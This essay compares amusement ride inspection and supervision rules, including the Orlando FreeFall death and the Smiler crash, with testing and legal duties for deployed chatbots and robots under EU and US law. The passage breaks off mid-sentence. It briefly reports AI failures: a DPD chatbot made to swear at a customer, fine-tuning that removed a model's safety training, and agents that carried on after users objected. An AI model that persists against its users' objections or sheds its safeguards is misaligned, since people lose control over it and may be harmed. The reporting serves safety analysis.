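No federal agency inspects permanent amusement rides in the United States. Congress removed them from the Consumer Product Safety Commission's (CPSC) authority in 1981, leaving it only travelling rides, as The Regulatory Review's *Amusement Park Regulation’s Bumpy Ride* explains. State oversight varies widely. In Pennsylvania, owners pay state-certified private inspectors to examine their rides every month. RidesDatabase's *U.S. Federal and State Amusement Ride Regulation* (2017) listed eight states, including Arizona, where no state agency had authority over rides. According to an older CPSC directory, Arizona law requires a yearly inspection by an insurer or a local official, but no state body oversees it.

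Most of the states without a ride-safety law have since passed one. Alabama's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Annual Inspection; Certificate; Daily Pre-opening Inspection Requirements* (2023), requires a certificate from a qualified inspector every year and after any major modification. In *Amusement Ride Safety* (2023), the industry's trade association IAAPA named Montana and Wyoming as the last two states without a law and said that neither had any permanent parks. The Montana Legislature then passed *An Act Revising Laws Related to Amusement Rides and Safety* (2025), which has rules similar to Alabama's and adds the daily check from F770. IAAPA (2025) then counted 49 states with such laws.

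An amusement ride can be subject to an inspection law without a public official inspecting it. Kansas required yearly inspections by private inspectors, who did not have to share their reports with the state. In 2016 a ten-year-old boy died on a Kansas water slide that the state had never inspected. The slide had seriously injured 13 people in the two years before, according to The Regulatory Review. In 2017 the state tightened its rules and made parks report injuries. An official who had seen the earlier injuries together might have closed the slide, though that is a guess.

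Florida's ride statute does not apply to a permanent park with at least 1,000 full-time employees and its own full-time safety inspectors. This exempts the parks with the most visitors, including Disney World and Universal Orlando. An exempt park only has to file a sworn statement each year that an inspection took place. According to RidesDatabase, public safety authorities do not investigate accidents at exempt parks, and the largest operators have reported serious injuries under a voluntary agreement since 2001.

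A fair argument for this exemption is that Disney's engineers see the same rides every day and probably understand them better than a state inspector who visits twice a year. But they work for the company that loses money when a ride closes, and outsiders can't easily tell when they have made a poor judgement. Montana, by contrast, does not let an operator's own employee act as its qualified inspector. A large hospital group with its own data scientists could make Florida's argument about AI. Its in-house experts are the right people to run the daily checks and the first tests, but the system should still have an outside examination, however competent they are.

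### What injury figures can show

The best-known figures on ride injuries come from a park survey that IAAPA commissions. The National Safety Council's *North America Fixed-Site Amusement Ride Safety Report, 2024 Update* (2025) estimates that permanent rides in the United States and Canada injured 1,495 people in 2024, 118 of them seriously, over about 1.9 billion rides. That is 0.78 injuries per million rides, close to the ten-year average of 0.75. An earlier IAAPA report found the 2019 rate statistically consistent with nearly every year since 2010, so small year-to-year changes mean little.

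These numbers have large gaps. Only 227 of the 443 parks answered, and they reported on themselves. The survey leaves out travelling fairs and water parks, so the Kansas death would not appear in it. The CPSC estimated from hospital records that about 37,000 people went to an emergency room in 2015 with amusement ride injuries, but its category includes bouncy castles and mechanical bulls. Woodcock found in a 2014 study that the true number of ride injuries was less than two-thirds of what the CPSC's data suggested. Britain's figures are no better, and HSE describes the injury reports from fairgrounds and theme parks in its inspection plan as "an unreliable measure" because so many are misclassified.

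Even the causes of ride accidents are uncertain. HSE tells operators that the vast majority come from poor maintenance or poor operation, but states in its inspectors' plan that very few reported injuries result from a ride failing or being operated incorrectly. Both could be true if most reported injuries are trips and bruises that HSE would not call ride accidents. In the American survey, the parks that answered an optional question attributed 66% of injuries to guests' behaviour, 15% to technical faults and 9% to staff. Parks have an obvious interest in attributing injuries to guests, and Woodcock notes that accident reports rarely collect much information about why riders broke the rules.

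We cannot tell from any of this how many injuries inspection prevents. That would require comparing similar parks with and without inspection, and nobody collects the uniform data needed. The states without laws had few parks, and the exempt parks in Florida are unlike the rest. A low injury rate could also be due to good design or careful staff. The case for inspecting rides rests mainly on the faults that inspectors find, such as the wrong bolts. Those faults are reasonable evidence that the checks do some good, but we cannot work out how much from them, and anyone who recommends similar checks for AI has to accept the same uncertainty.

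### The same layers for an AI system

Ride law doesn't cover these robots and chatbots. Ontario's regulation applies to machines that entertain people by moving them, and a robot that kicks beside a crowd doesn't carry anyone. The table shows how two deployers could apply each layer voluntarily.

| Ride | Hotel chatbot | Robot in a shopping centre |
|---|---|---|
| Design review and prototype test | The developers evaluate the model and the finished chatbot | The maker tests the robot's balance, the force of its joints and its emergency stop |
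| Test at first installation | The hotel tries the chatbot with its own documents and its guests' usual questions | The operator runs the whole routine on the actual floor, with no audience |
| Re-inspection after a move or alteration | The hotel repeats its tests after a change of model, instructions or documents | The operator repeats the run at every venue and after any reprogramming |
| Daily check | Staff or a script put a short, fixed set of questions to the chatbot | Staff check the remote control, stop button and barriers, sign a form and run the routine once |
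| Periodic independent examination | Someone who works for neither the hotel nor the builder tests it every year | An independent engineer examines the robot every year |
| Permit | None | None in most places; a development zone in Beijing has begun a trial |

The developer carries out the first layer of inspection, and the deployer sees it only through the supplier's documents. The deployer's own work begins with an acceptance test, which it runs in its own setting before the public uses the system. The hotel, for example, should ask the chatbot about the granola it serves. Kitchen and reception staff should write many of the questions, because they know what guests ask and how they phrase it. Some questions should have no answer in the documents the chatbot uses, to test whether it admits this or invents an answer. The hotel should also decide in advance which mistakes would stop the launch,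 because it may be tempted to excuse them once it has seen the results.

A chatbot needs testing again after a change. In January 2024, a customer in Britain who could not find his parcel got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear at him and write a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. Nobody was hurt, but an update could just as easily remove a chatbot's instruction to pass allergy questions to a person. ASTM's rule for amusement rides, if applied to chatbots, would have required DPD to test the updated system without the public before reopening it.

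A script can check a chatbot each morning by asking it perhaps 50 questions and comparing the answers with approved ones. This costs very little but can miss errors, as automatic checks on rides can. HSE warns that a ride's control system may not detect whether a restraint fits the passenger properly, even when the system meets every standard. Similarly, a script that looks for the word "nuts" would pass both "contains nuts" and "contains no nuts". Somebody at the hotel should therefore read a sample of the answers.

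A hotel doesn't need a permit to put a chatbot into use. No authority keeps the chatbot offline until it has passed a test, so a busy manager can postpone the acceptance test indefinitely. The ride industry has lobbied hard against federal oversight, but it accepts permits in principle. IAAPA's *Ride Safety Regulation* recommends that a public authority issue them and that qualified inspectors examine every ride periodically. Requiring a permit for every chatbot would be excessive, since most can do little harm, but robots that perform close to children are similar enough to rides to justify one.

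### How many tests are enough

An acceptance test with no failures is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a hotel chain's staff hold 300 test conversations with a chatbot before launch, and none produces a dangerous answer. After launch, the chatbot has 20,000 conversations a month.

Let *p* be the true share of conversations that go wrong. A single test conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent ones all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the highest *p* that would still leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 300 tests without a failure, the limit is 3/300, or 1%.

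The chain can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, which would allow up to about 200 dangerous answers among the 20,000 given each month.

| Test conversations, all without failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 20,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 2,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 200 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 20 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | about 2 |

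The true rate may be far below these limits, or even zero, but a small test can't distinguish a very safe chatbot from a moderately dangerous one. If one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, the chain will have about 20 failures a month, yet 300 test conversations will all go well about 74% of the time. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Employees tend to write clear questions in full sentences, while a guest may type half a question on her phone in Portuguese. If guests' questions are harder than the test questions, the true failure rate could be well above the limit. The tests also have to be independent, so rewording one question 300 times does not count as 300 tests. Whoever marks the answers has to be able to recognise a wrong one, which for allergens means checking with the kitchen.

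Suppose also that only 2% of conversations concern allergies. A representative sample of 300 will then contain about six of them. Six correct answers are consistent with a failure rate on allergy questions of up to 39%, or about 157 of the 400 such conversations in a month. The chain would learn much more by holding 300 test conversations about allergies alone. If it found no failures, the upper limit for allergy questions would fall to 1%, or four conversations a month. It would learn almost nothing about other subjects from these tests, so it has to decide beforehand which mistakes could injure someone and focus most of its testing on them.

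Time is the main constraint on testing a robot. Running a two-minute martial-arts routine 300 times takes ten hours, and running it 30,000 times takes 1,000 hours. No rental firm will run 1,000 hours of tests for a weekend booking. The maker could spread them over many robots, but the shopping centre will have to rely on distance and barriers to protect people from failures that a few rehearsals can't rule out.

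### What deployers do in practice

Local testing is common in American hospitals, where a mistake can kill. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., *Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used AI or other predictive models, for example to identify patients whose condition was likely to worsen. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money, and those that built their own models, were more likely to run these tests.

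The hospitals reported this themselves, and those that said yes may have done anything from a thorough study to a brief check. Even so, nearly four in ten of the hospitals that used such models did not report testing their accuracy locally. Most got their models from the company that supplied their electronic patient records, so many may have assumed the supplier's testing was enough.

An AI system may perform worse at the organisation that deploys it than its developer reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) examined a tool from the records company Epic that hundreds of hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study compared the tool's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The probability that the tool gave a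 patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert setting the researchers examined, the tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Epic disputed the study's methods, but the hospital had learned how the tool performed on its own patients, which it could not have found in Epic's documents.

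Small hospitals are the least able to run such a study but may have the most reason to want one, since their patients may differ from those in the developer's data. Like the forty guesthouses, they could share the cost of a test, though each would still need a short local check.

In July 2023, New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

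The audit is narrow. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. If the tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The law requires this comparison for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, unless a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law stops it.

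Few employers seem to have published the documents that the law requires. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, had concluded that it did not apply to them, or used no such tool, and the paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

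The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, three-quarters of their test calls did not reach the right department.

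Ride inspection avoids much of this trouble because rides are in plain view. Washington State L&I's *Amusement ride safety permits and inspections* tells visitors to look for a sticker near the controls that shows whether the ride has passed an inspection in the past year. An official at a fair can see every ride and ask for its paperwork. But nobody can tell from a job advertisement whether software will rank the applicants. An audit law for AI therefore probably needs a public register of who uses which system, or a regulator that can demand this information without waiting for a complaint.

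### Where a ride is a poor model for AI

Tests of a chatbot can cover only a tiny part of what people might type. Users can ask anything in any language, paste in a restaurant's menu, or try to trick the system into ignoring its instructions. A carousel's designer, by contrast, knows roughly how much the passengers will weigh and how fast the ride will turn, so they can calculate the forces and add a safety margin.

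A yearly inspection makes sense for amusement rides because they deteriorate gradually, and metal usually cracks visibly before it breaks. Software doesn't wear out this way. A chatbot can answer allergy questions correctly for eleven months, and then its developer can replace the model overnight, without any early sign that an inspector could notice.

The single empty cycle that ASTM requires each morning is often enough to reveal a broken latch, because the latch is usually broken on every cycle. But a chatbot may give a dangerous answer only once in 500 attempts at the same question. By the calculation above, one safe answer would be consistent with almost any failure rate.

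One reply is that if an AI system can change overnight, the deployer should test it every morning and after every update. Testing a chatbot is much cheaper than testing a ride, because a computer can ask it thousands of questions overnight. The reply is right about large and obvious changes. A morning test with 50 well-chosen questions would probably have caught a fault like DPD's before many customers met it, and would show if the hotel's chatbot suddenly stopped passing allergy questions to a person.

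The reply is much weaker for rare failures, because an update can make earlier results useless. Suppose the developer changes the model every two weeks, so the hotel chain's chatbot has about 10,000 real conversations on each version. Even if staff could read every one and found no mistake, they could conclude only that the failure rate was below about 3 in 10,000. The next version would arrive before they had the roughly 30,000 conversations needed to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. The chain could run that many artificial conversations before each update, but the value of the results would depend on how closely its invented guests resembled real ones.

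Testing a system more often doesn't cover the questions that nobody thought to test. Asking the same 50 questions every morning only shows whether the answers to those questions have changed. Adding real questions from past conversations will slowly improve the set, but people will keep asking new ones.

The deployer also can't repeat its tests after an update it doesn't know about. A daily test would reveal some unannounced updates, but only the next morning, after several hundred guests had used the new version. Many developers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for some months. A hotel whose builder uses that option can repeat the acceptance test on each new version before guests use it. The hotel can choose when to switch, but only until the developer withdraws the old version.

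Restricting what a system can do often helps more than testing it more frequently. If a guesthouse's chatbot answers allergy questions only from a list of approved replies, staff can check every reply.

A robot that performs a fixed routine is much closer to a fairground ride. Its joints wear, its movements repeat, and an operator can rehearse them where the audience will stand. An inspector could find a loose joint or a stop button that doesn't work, much as on a carousel. But a robot that passes every test in the morning can still hit a child who climbs over the barrier in the afternoon, as happened in Linyi.

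## Following the maker's instructions, and when changes make the deployer a maker

A deployer that alters a product, or uses it in a way the maker ruled out, may no longer be able to rely on earlier tests and inspections. It may also take on legal duties that would otherwise belong to the maker.

A deployer uses a product within its instructions when it keeps to the maker's stated purpose and conditions, as a hotel does when it lets guests ask a guest chatbot about breakfast. An adjustment is a change that the maker has provided for, such as choosing the chatbot's language. A substantial modification goes beyond what the maker provided for and is large enough that the law treats whoever carried it out as the product's maker. A deployer can also break the instructions without changing the product, as when a ride operator lets on someone who is too heavy. That may well be negligent, but it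 doesn't make the operator the ride's maker.

These boundaries matter because a maker has to show that a product is safe before anyone uses it, and few hotels or shops could produce the tests and documents needed to do that.

### The Orlando FreeFall

The Orlando FreeFall was a drop tower at ICON Park, an entertainment complex in Florida. It lifted 30 riders up a 430-foot (131-metre) tower, tilted them forward and dropped them. The Austrian company Funtime built the ride, a company in the Slingshot Group operated it, and ICON Park was the landlord. The ride opened in December 2021 and passed a state inspection that month. On 24 March 2022, Tyre Sampson, a 14-year-old from Missouri, slipped out of his seat as the ride braked and fell to his death.

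A harness came down over each rider, and a sensor switched on a safety light once the harness reached a set position. The ride could not start unless the lights were on. Forensic engineers hired by the state found marks showing that the sensors on seats 1 and 2 had been moved after they were first secured, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando FreeFall ride death*. Sampson was in seat 1, where the engineers measured a gap of about 7 inches (18 centimetres) between harness and seat, compared with an average of 3.33 inches (8.5 centimetres) on the ride.

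iNFOnews reports that the engineers then put two tall people in the seat with the harness open by 6 to 10 inches, and both slipped through. The engineers found no mechanical or electrical failure. In a video of the accident, attendants tell each other that the light was on. It was on, but that no longer meant the harness was tight enough to hold the rider.

Following the manual would have kept Sampson off the ride. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Orlando FreeFall rider death*, the 176-page manual set a maximum weight of 130 kilograms (about 286 pounds) and instructed staff to check that large guests fitted within the contours of the seat. If a guest did not fit, the instruction was "Do not let this person ride". Sampson weighed 383 pounds (173 kilograms) at autopsy, according to Anderson (2022), in *Florida hits amusement park ride operator with $250,000 fine and lifetime ban*. But the Slingshot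 Group's marketing director told a local television station that there was "really no weight restriction unless you cannot fit in the seat", according to News 6's *New records show Orlando FreeFall has weight limit* (2022). Under that rule the harness was the main limit on a rider's size, and someone had changed how far it had to close.

Who knew about the change is still disputed. In November 2022 the state alleged in a complaint that attendants had instructions to put "larger guests" in seats 1 and 2, and took this as a sign that the operator knew those seats were different. According to the complaint, an unsupervised trainee with three days' experience was running the ride (Spectrum News, 2022). The operator asked for a hearing. It denied that the ride's owners knew of the adjustments and that the adjustments broke the maker's guidelines. It also disputed that the maker's instructions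 contained a weight limit specific to this ride (FOX 35 Orlando, *Orlando Free Fall owner, Slingshot Group, appeals state fine*).

The engineers' initial report did not establish when the sensors were moved. In a 2025 lawsuit, a maintenance technician alleged that he had warned his manager and the ride's owner about the sensors before the accident. *Ride operator ignored safety concerns before teen's fatal fall, technician says* (Schneider, 2025) also reports the technician's claim that someone asked him afterwards to fill in blank maintenance logs. These are one former employee's allegations. If the state was right about the seating instruction, it seems to be stronger evidence, because there is little reason to send large riders to two particular seats unless somebody knows those seats open wider.

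The maker, Funtime, had also made a questionable judgement. One of its managers had written, in a letter attached to the manual, that the ride needed no seat belts because its restraints did more than the rules required. The change to the sensors did not protect Funtime from liability. Sampson's parents settled with the operator and the landlord, and in December 2024 a jury ordered Funtime to pay them $310 million, according to ABC News' *Jury awards $310 million to parents of teen killed in fall* (2024).

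### What Florida changed

After the accident, Florida's ride regulator drafted reforms in *Framework for Ride Safety Legislation*. It proposed that safety sensors should not be "capable of adjustments" beyond the manufacturer's maximum tolerance, the furthest a setting may safely depart from its intended value. It also proposed that an independent laboratory review and certify permanent rides.

The legislature weakened both ideas and then dropped them. The Florida House of Representatives bill, *An act relating to safety standards for amusement rides* (2023), would have forbidden operators to adjust sensors beyond the maker's tolerances, but would not have required sensors that physically could not move that far. It would also have let the maker certify a ride in place of a laboratory. The version the Florida Legislature enacted, *An act relating to safety standards for amusement rides* (2023),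 has no rule on sensor tolerances. It requires a certificate only from the maker, and only for permanent rides that first operate in Florida after 1 July 2023.

The Tyre Sampson Act instead widened the definition of "major modification". Florida already required a licensed engineer to certify a ride before it reopened after a major modification, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2023). But the old definition covered only changes to a ride's structural or operational characteristics, so an operator could have argued that moving a sensor didn't count. The new definition includes any change to safety systems that alters the ride's settings from those in the maker's design criteria or manual. The Bureau of Fair Rides Inspection (2023), which enforces the law, told ride owners that their annual paperwork must now name whoever authorised a major modification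 and give the date. Inspectors can also ask to see how staff load riders and what the restraints measure.

This law would have required an engineer to examine seats 1 and 2 before anyone rode in them, but only if the operator asked for one. An operator that moves a sensor without telling anyone can still go unnoticed until an inspector measures the gap. The regulator's first idea, a sensor that can't move too far, was better in this respect because it didn't depend on anyone's honesty. It would have been harder to apply to old rides whose makers have closed, though the House bill dealt with that by letting an engineer set the tolerance. A laboratory's certificate would not have caught a change made after the ride opened, but it might have led someone outside the company to question the decision to leave out seat belts.

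The builder of a hotel chatbot can easily lock the instruction that sends allergy questions to a person, so that staff editing the chatbot's tone or greeting cannot delete it by mistake. This applies the same idea as a sensor that won't move too far.

### Following instructions under the EU AI Act

Article 26(1) of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to make sure they follow the instructions for use. If the instructions for a tool that ranks job applicants exclude applications in Polish, a shop could set the tool to reject those applications and train its staff to read them instead. In Orlando, a weighing scale at the foot of the tower would have been such a measure, and a lawyer for Sampson's mother complained that there wasn't one.

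A deployer must report risks and suspend use even when the risk may come from following the maker's instructions.

### Three ways to become a provider

A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system without having built anything. The European Commission's *Article 25* page summarises three ways in which this happens:

1. Name: it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the provider's duties differently.
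2. Substantial modification: it changes a high-risk system substantially, and the system remains high-risk.
3. Purpose: it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Before selling a system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the Act's definition, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in that assessment and the change either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A provider can therefore give its customers more freedom by planning for their changes. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool has assessed it with experience counting for 20% to 50% of an applicant's score. A shop can move the setting from 30% to 40% without making a substantial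 modification. If the shop retrains the tool on its own past hires, it has probably made one, because the maker's results on accuracy and bias no longer describe the tool.

Many cases will be less clear. AI systems change often, and in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility is shared along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

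Under the Act, a system's intended purpose includes the uses the provider describes in its sales material as well as those in the manual. If a developer advertises a general assistant as good at shortlisting job applicants, a shop that uses it for shortlisting has not changed its purpose, and the developer should remain the provider. A deployer that relies on an advertised use should keep a copy of the sales material.

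A deployer that becomes a provider has to manage the system's risks throughout its life, write detailed technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment, attach the CE mark that indicates compliance and register the system. Data Protection Report warns that the documentation is harder to compile after development ends. For example, a shop that retrained a hiring tool would have to document a model without having seen its original training.

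Article 25 is meant to solve this by requiring the original provider to help. The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the necessary information, as Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* sets out. It must also give the technical access and assistance the new provider can reasonably expect. For the retrained hiring tool, this could mean the original test results, a description of the training data and access for further tests.

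However, the original provider need not hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the supplier's terms can therefore leave a customer that makes such a change with all the provider's duties and no right to the documents it needs to perform them. This is fair to a supplier that never wanted its restaurant chatbot to judge job applicants, but hard on a small customer that never read the terms. It also gives suppliers a reason to include the sentence even if they don't expect anyone to attempt such a change.

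### What model developers require of their business customers

Language model developers set conditions of use in their contracts. These conditions apply alongside any statute and usually take effect long before it does.

Anthropic's usage policy, effective September 2025, lists high-risk uses that include medical and legal guidance, insurance decisions and hiring. When a business uses Anthropic's models to advise consumers or make decisions about them in these areas, a qualified professional must review the result first, and the business must disclose that AI helped produce it. Any customer-facing chatbot must tell customers that it is AI, even if its use is not high-risk.

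OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas such as employment, housing and medicine without human review. They also forbid customers to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

Both policies leave most of the practical work to the customer, which has to find a reviewer, decide whether that person is qualified, give them enough time and check that the output is accurate in its own setting. Neither policy sets an acceptable error rate. An answer about nuts in the granola would probably not count as medical advice under either policy, so the hotel could give such answers without review and still comply.

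The hotel may not know about these conditions, because the model developer's contract is with the company that built the chatbot, and that company may not pass them on. If someone breaches the conditions, the developer can cut off access to the model, which would take the chatbot offline without compensating anyone. The hotel should ask the builder which model the chatbot uses and what that model's developer forbids.

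### Four versions of the hotel chatbot

If the hotel uses the chatbot exactly as supplied, to answer guests' questions, it remains a deployer. Putting its logo in the chat window does not make the hotel a provider under Article 25, because the chatbot isn't high-risk. However, a hotel that commissioned the chatbot may be a provider under the Act's general definition.

In the second version, the manager uploads the hotel's documents and writes some custom instructions. The builder provides a page for this, so these are adjustments. But suppose guests complain about waiting for replies from reception, and the manager adds the sentence "Always answer guests yourself and never refer them to staff". The chatbot may now answer allergy questions that the builder designed it to pass on to staff. Legally, little has changed, and Article 25 does not apply because the chatbot is still not high-risk.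 In practice, the manager has done something close to moving the sensors in Orlando. She has altered a safeguard to serve more customers, nothing on the screen shows the change, and the builder's test results no longer describe the chatbot that guests use. A court deciding a negligence claim would probably care more about that sentence than about the hotel's status under the AI Act.

In the third version, the hotel pays a contractor to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples so that its internal numbers change. The result is still a chatbot for guests, and Article 25 still does not apply. But the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, under which the hotel could in theory become the provider of a new model. The Act does not specify how much change that takes, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains, but the Commission has issued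 guidelines on this. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, whoever modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If they cannot find or estimate the original figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations.

The hotel will not come near this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Suppose the contractor uses 5,000 old conversations of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 7.5 million tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the computation is

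6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (7.5 × 10⁶) = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly 90,000 times as much.

Computation is a poor measure of danger, however. In a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning one of OpenAI's models on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, removed much of its safety training. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken it somewhat. The threshold makes sense for deciding who must document a model, since a hotel that has added a few thousand conversations can't describe how the original model was trained. But a fine-tuned chatbot below the threshold may still be less safe than the original, so the hotel needs to test it again.

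The fourth version involves no technical change. The hotel needs a receptionist, and the manager pastes 60 CVs into the guest chatbot and asks it to rank them. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, and the builder never intended the chatbot for it. Data Protection Report says a deployer can accidentally become a provider by using a general-purpose tool this way, and recommends a policy and, ideally, technical controls to prevent it. From December 2027, the hotel would have all of a provider's duties for the chatbot. It could also breach the model developer's policy if nobody reviewed the ranking. It would be more sensible for the hotel to buy a tool made for hiring or have someone read the CVs.

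The hotel has hardly any duties under the Act if it fine-tunes the guest chatbot, but it takes on the full set if it uses the unaltered chatbot to rank CVs. A deployer can't rely on Article 25 to judge which changes are physically dangerous.

### Should the law regulate those who modify models?

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider what lawmakers should do about "downstream developers", organisations that modify a model built by another, "upstream" developer. Modification includes fine-tuning the model and building software around it to extend what it can do, which is called scaffolding. The hotel's software supplier is therefore a downstream developer, and a hotel that fine-tunes the model becomes one too. Their analysis does not cover a hotel that uses the chatbot as supplied.

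One concern is that a modification can make a model more capable or remove its safeguards, on purpose or by accident, and so make the rules imposed upstream ineffective. The upstream developer cannot predict every modification, and the downstream developer may lack the information to recognise the effects of its own changes.

Lawmakers could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them test modified models for dangerous new capabilities and report incidents. But there are many downstream developers, from individuals to large corporations, and the burden would be heaviest for the smallest. Lawmakers could instead require upstream developers to build in safeguards and limit what customers may modify. These rules would be easier to enforce because they would apply to a few well-resourced companies, but those companies might forbid useful changes, and a regulator could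 do little directly if their safeguards failed. The least demanding option is to publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies, but this may not be enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now, and rules on modification when lawmakers regulate upstream developers. They would impose direct duties on downstream developers only if those developers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

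This order makes sense for the dangers they mostly have in mind, such as a model that helps someone acquire a biological weapon. Few modifications could cause a catastrophe, and the upstream developer is well placed to prevent many of them. The order works less well for ordinary injuries, because no model developer can write a safeguard for a granola recipe it doesn't know about, and a regulator watching for dangerous capabilities would have no interest in a hotel chatbot. The existing duty of care suits those cases better than any of the new rules, because it already applies to whoever makes the change.

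### Instructions that nobody can follow

Makers often write instructions to protect themselves. A chatbot's terms might require a hotel to verify every answer before relying on it, even though the hotel uses the chatbot to answer guests at night when nobody is at reception. If normal use breaches the instructions, the maker can blame the deployer for any accident. On this view, a duty to follow instructions gives makers a reason to write more warnings and does little for safety.

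The objection holds for instructions like that one. The FreeFall manual's instruction to "check that they fit within the contours of the seat" also left a lot to the judgement of an attendant with three days' experience. But the same pages gave a weight limit of 130 kilograms, which anyone with a scale can apply. A vague instruction does not excuse a deployer for ignoring a precise one next to it.

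EU law also limits how far providers can write instructions to protect themselves, at least for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires instructions to be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. Sales material helps define a system's intended purpose, so a provider can't easily advertise a use in its brochure and then exclude it in the manual. The provider must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. These rules don't cover the hotel's chatbot, which isn't high-risk, but the hotel can apply the same standards when it chooses a supplier.

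A deployer that receives an instruction it cannot follow should ask the maker in writing what the instruction means in practice. The hotel could ask whether "verify every answer" allows it to approve a fixed list of replies about allergens in advance and have the chatbot use only those. If the maker agrees, the hotel has an instruction it can follow and a record of it. If the maker insists that a person check each answer before the guest sees it, the product isn't suitable for answering allergy questions at midnight, and the hotel should turn that function off.

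## Supervising the system while the public is present

Supervision means watching a system while people use it or stand near it, and stepping in when something goes wrong. It differs from inspection, which means examining the system, usually before the public uses it. A robot that passed its morning inspection still needs a supervisor in the afternoon, because a child may climb over the barrier. Supervision can't replace inspection either, because someone watching the robot can't see a worn joint inside its leg.

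Supervision can prevent an injury only if four conditions hold:

1. Sight: the supervisor can see the problem, directly or through a camera, log or alert.
2. Understanding: she recognises it as a problem and knows what to do about it.
3. Authority: she may stop the system without first asking a manager.
4. Time: the stop takes effect before anyone gets hurt.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies reported failures of AI systems, draws similar distinctions. An error may go unnoticed, there may be no time left to stop it, or the attempt to stop it may not work. With the less autonomous systems, the most common reason interventions failed was that the AI carried on, or became more insistent, after the user objected (25 of 42 incidents). A hotel therefore needs a way to stop its chatbot that doesn't depend on the chatbot accepting a correction.

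### The Smiler collision

The Smiler is a rollercoaster at Alton Towers, Britain's largest theme park. On 2 June 2015 a train carrying 16 people hit an empty train that had stopped on the track, and two young women in the front row each lost part of a leg. WiredGov's *Alton Towers’ owners fined £5million over Smiler crash* reports that HSE's investigators found no defect in the rails, the trains or the computer that controls their spacing, so an inspector who had examined the ride that morning would probably have passed it.

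The judge in *Regina (HSE) v Merlin Attractions Operations Limited* (Chambers, 2016) described how the accident happened. The track is divided into blocks, and a computer halts any train that is about to enter an occupied one. Around midday, engineers came to fix a fault. They switched the ride to a maintenance mode that let them override the computer, fixed the fault and added a fifth train to the four already running. A second team came to help. The first empty test train lost speed in a headwind, and the engineers had to move it by hand. A second test train failed to complete a loop and rolled back into a dip. Staff then let the passengers set off, and the computer halted their train before it reached the occupied block. The engineers thought this stop was related to the earlier fault. They did not realise that the ride now had five trains, so they believed the track was clear and overrode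 the stop.

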